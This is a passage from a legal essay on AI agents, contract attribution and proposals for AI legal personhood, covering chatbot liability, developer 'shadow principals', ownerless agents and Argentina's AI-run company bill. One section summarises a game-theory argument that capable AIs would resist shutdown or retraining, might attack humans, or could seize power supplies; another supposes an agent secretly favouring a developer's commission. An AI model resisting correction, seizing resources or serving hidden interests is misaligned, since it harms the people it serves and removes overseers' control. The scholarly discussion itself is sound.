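Hoffman, who agrees with much of Toomey's theory, thinks the disputes that reach court will be of this messier kind. In one of his examples, a company's purchasing program completes 12,000 transactions in a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that requires the company to cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the company takes the goods and pays the invoices. Nobody at the company agreed to the clause in any real sense, but the suppliers shipped the goods in reliance on the deal. Hoffman argues that companies would automate more and disclaim more if "my agent did it" were a defence.

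Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Although the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, the case illustrates how treating software as a person might benefit the company that uses it. If the argument had succeeded, the passenger would have had a claim against the chatbot instead of the airline.

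### The developer's influence

So far we have assumed that each program acts for only one party. Lee (2025) disputes this in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*. She uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents, and argues that they keep a persistent and largely hidden influence over how the agents act, even while the agents are supposedly working for their users. She thinks current agency law can't deal with these companies adequately, but she wants to adapt it rather than abandon it.

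Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for the best camera under $1,200. The developer earns a commission from one seller, and the agent buys that seller's camera for $1,000 when an equally good one costs $900. Under Mik's rule, the shopper has bought the camera, because the seller received an order that reasonably appeared to come from the shopper. The developer's influence matters to a separate claim, in which the shopper would try to recover the extra $100 from the developer.

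But a human agent would owe the shopper loyalty. If the agent secretly took a commission from the seller, the shopper could usually claim the commission and often cancel the purchase too. A tool can't owe a duty of loyalty, so if the AI agent is only a tool, the shopper needs another rule that imposes a similar duty on the developer. Consumer law or the developer's own terms might do so, though a developer is unlikely to accept that duty voluntarily.

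It may also be unfair to treat the shopper like a trading firm. B2C2 wrote its own program and chose its own fallback price, whereas a shopper usually can't inspect the agent or change how it ranks cameras. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) points out that the common law has traditionally held consumers and companies to different standards of reasonable behaviour. A court could still attribute the order to the shopper but allow for this difference, for instance by more readily finding that the seller should have noticed something was wrong.

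## Do the arguments for giving AI legal status answer her case?

Mik's main premise rules out intelligence and consciousness as reasons to make AI systems legal persons, but it leaves open making them persons because this would be useful. Mik has answered one argument from usefulness herself, by denying that software must be a legal person for the contracts it makes to be valid. The replies below to the other arguments come from other writers or follow from her premises.

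### A defendant with 10,000 dollars

Suppose a legislature makes a delivery robot a legal person so that people it injures can sue it. The robot's only asset is $10,000 from its operator, and it causes a crash that costs other people $1 million. The victims sue the robot, win, and collect one cent for every dollar they lost. If the robot's liability replaces the operator's, they cannot recover the other $990,000. If the operator remains liable as well, the victims will sue the operator, and the robot's personhood will have given them only access to money that came from the operator. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls damages from a machine that owns nothing "an empty formality".

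Compulsory insurance would help the victims, but it would work just as well without making the robot a person. The same objection applies to the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons.

Kelvin Low, who wrote with Mik about mistaken prices, has also argued against AI personhood in *The Future of Machines*, written with two other law professors, Wan and Wu. They object that it would shield the assets of manufacturers, programmers and users from the people their systems injure. This creates moral hazard, meaning that those who take a risk no longer bear its cost. Say a $50,000 brake upgrade would remove a 10% chance of the $1 million crash. An operator who must pay for the whole loss faces an expected cost of $100,000 and buys the upgrade. If the operator can lose only the robot's $10,000, the expected cost falls to $1,000 and the upgrade is no longer worth buying.

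Supporters of AI personhood can reply that companies already let their owners avoid personal liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a taxi had hit a pedestrian. The owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. Low and colleagues accept that companies have this problem but see no reason to make it worse by granting AI personhood.

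Companies also offer a benefit in return, because separating their assets from those of their investors lets thousands of people put money into a business they don't run without risking their homes. *Property/Personhood and AI*, the trio's 2024 chapter, says AI systems don't need this separation in the same way. A delivery robot doesn't have thousands of small investors. Its operator may, but then the operator is probably a company, and its investors are already protected.

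The other difference is that companies have people in them, as the signatories of the 2018 open letter also pointed out. A prosecutor can charge a company with almost any offence, but the threat of punishment influences its directors, managers and employees. Low and colleagues write that an AI system is purely technical, so making it a defendant would dilute criminal liability "to a vanishing point".

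### Selected rights and duties

An AI system may need only a few parts of personhood. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood much as Kurki does, as a bundle of rights and obligations, which societies put together to solve particular problems. The holder must have a stable name or address so that others can find it and hold it to its obligations. An AI system could then be a contracting party that courts can punish, without having a vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, agree with Mik that intelligence and consciousness don't settle who is a person, but reach the opposite conclusion.

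Their main example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and the program keeps running for years before it harms someone. They compare the program to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In maritime law, the victim can bring a claim against the ship itself, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the judgment. A court might likewise seize the program's money or cancel the registration that allows it to trade, after which other businesses would have to refuse to deal with it.

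They also suggest a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. Each AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. But the Roman fund also capped the owner's losses, and a modern fund with the same cap would limit what victims could recover, as in the example of the $10,000 robot.

The comparison with ships has its limits. A ship may be worth millions and can be in only one port at a time, so its owner has good reason to come and reclaim it. A program can copy itself and start again under new credentials, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that a "single" agent is often several instances running on more than one model, so a court might struggle to identify which AI caused the harm. Courts also do not have to regard a ship as a person to arrest it. In 1998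 the House of Lords dismissed the ship's personhood as a fiction and treated the owners as the real defendants, and English courts continued to arrest ships.

Courts can seize tools, so Mik's argument gives no reason to oppose a statute that lets them freeze an ownerless program's account. Such a statute would give victims much of what Leibo and colleagues want. Mik would have to object only if the program could make contracts in its own name or enforce its own rights.

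Leibo and colleagues considered a simpler rule, requiring every AI system to have a human or company as its sponsor, but found it inadequate. One of their reasons is that owners might escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. Attributing the system's actions to its operator already solves this problem for contracts, and strict liability could solve it for accidents. Their other reason, that there may be no sponsor to find, is more serious.

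### Rights for the sake of human safety

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights in order to protect humans. They focus on systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. Under present law, such a system is a company's property, and the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist.

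They model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player can attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own business.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side also attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. The dilemma assumes that the winner gets the loser's resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that fighting destroys much of what both sides want.

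Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it too fragile, because humans would grant it and could take it back. It also works only for some payoffs. AIs would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer putting the AIs to work over leaving them alone. There is enough to satisfy both if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

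Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. For this to work, the AI would need rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, to own property, so that nobody could take its earnings, and to sue people who damage it.

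The calculation does not discount later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that if the players valued later gains less, they would in general just need more trades, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would total only 3,000. Very frequent trading might solve this, since little time would pass between trades.

A bigger problem is that, even with contract rights, a side that expects an attack does better to attack, and get 1,000, than to keep trading and get nothing. So the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. If a long peace is worth 6,000 to each side, each does better to trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein answer that law can coordinate expectations, giving each side reason to expect peace from the other.

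Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because her half hour is worth $500. To save scarce chips for its own projects, an AI might likewise pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better. But the arrangement works only if people don't consume whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

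Mik's rule of attribution binds the operator to the program's deals and gives the operator the proceeds, whereas Salib and Goldstein want the AI to keep the proceeds. If their model is right, they have found a purpose for AI personhood that existing rules don't serve. A legislature could partly serve that purpose without creating a new legal person. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, with a human to enforce the trust, and trustees could hold an AI's earnings on similar terms. But the AI would then depend on humans to keep their word, which was also the problem with the right not to be deleted.

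A better reply for Mik would be that no AI system needs these rights yet. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that humans can reliably control the systems of early 2026. But that may soon change, and Mik claims that no increase in intelligence would turn a tool into a person.

### An agent with nobody behind it

Mik's rule attributes a program's acts to its operator, so if nobody can find out who launched the program, there is nobody to sue on the contract. Strict liability fails for the same reason.

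Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, takes up this case in a 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She is concerned with AI agents that have no identifiable developer or deployer, unlike those that a single firm builds and runs or those with a separate developer and deployer, both known. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability, and finds that each fails for these agents because there is nobody to bear responsibility.

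Even so, she argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include companies, Hindu idols, rivers and the *waqf*, an Islamic endowment. An ownerless AI agent has no such officeholder. Making it a legal person would give the lawsuit a named party, but one "without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

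Rajagopalan instead proposes requirements drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers, which could apply to AI agents without making them legal persons. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, proof that someone can pay for damage, and records covering their whole lifecycle. The authorities could also suspend them.

The proposal fits Mik's view, because a register would identify the operator that her rule needs. It also shows that old principles may need new mechanisms before they can work. Werbach argues more bluntly in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot close the gap alone, and he too recommends registration.

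People who want to hide won't register. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, considers cases where "the only thing we can point at is the agent itself". Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, describes how the law could reach such agents by regulating everyone they deal with. Even an ownerless agent has to buy computing power and move money, so cloud and payment companies would face liability for serving any agent that lacked registration or capital. The title alludes to a 2013 American programme that pressed banks to drop payday lenders and other lawful businesses. Companies worried about liability might well turn away harmless agents too.

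Some victims will still find nobody to sue. The same thing happens when a driver hits a pedestrian and speeds off. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates the pedestrian without the car having to be a legal person. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by untraceable programs, and it would hold more than $10,000.

### Chesterman's open door

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, reaches nearly the same practical conclusion as Mik. He regards present AI systems as tools and property, and compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. Mik relies on what has counted as a reason for personhood in the past, while Chesterman worries more about the consequences of granting it. He argues that states could make AI systems legal persons but don't have to, and for now shouldn't, because the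 people who build and sell the systems could use their personhood to avoid responsibility.

Chesterman would reconsider legal personhood for AI if a future system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, but Mik thinks consciousness has never been a ground for personhood. Chesterman points to the emancipation of slaves and women, which he thinks grew out of people's ability to imagine the suffering of others. That history is a difficulty for Mik's view, since abolitionists insisted that slaves could think and suffer. She could answer that slaves were entitled to personhood because they were human, which no AI system will ever be.

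Chesterman also lists the option of letting AI systems act for humans in limited fields such as trading and logistics, as agents without personhood. Mik might not accept this, because she rejects agency theories. She would probably have less trouble with another of his options, a statute that reserves legal personality for human beings and their institutions.

### State bans and Argentina's "non-human corporations"

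Some American states have passed laws along these lines. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and much else. Judging by these lists, the legislators were at least as worried about personhood for nature as for AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 deals only with AI and would prevent AI systems from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors.

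The bans match Mik's conclusion, but on her view they are hardly needed, because existing law already gives no ground for treating AI as a person. They mainly stop judges and officials from departing from that position, and a later legislature can repeal them. A ban on AI personhood alone also leaves open whether software may run a company, which is already a legal person. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued a decade ago that the flexible rules for limited liability companies would let a program control one with no human members, though other scholars dispute this.

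Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants the law to openly allow companies run by AI. His government sent Congress a bill in late May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. These corporations could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. The company would be the legal person and the AI would manage it, although news reports often describe the bill as giving legal personality to AI.

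The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who quarrelled publicly with Milei over the plan in June, objected that no one can hold an AI agent accountable. In Pearson's account, he asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. The proposed companies could own money, though, and the bill would still require some human involvement. Stanciuc reports that even the most autonomous type would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If that liability covers only the debts of setting up the company, someone the company injures five years later may find as little money in its account as the delivery robot's victims did.

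On 11 August, Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported that the government's allies had revived the Senate committee debate on the bill despite criticism. Later that month the government decided to amend the bill, chiefly the part on automated companies, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported. The bill had still not become law on 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who feared it would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity".
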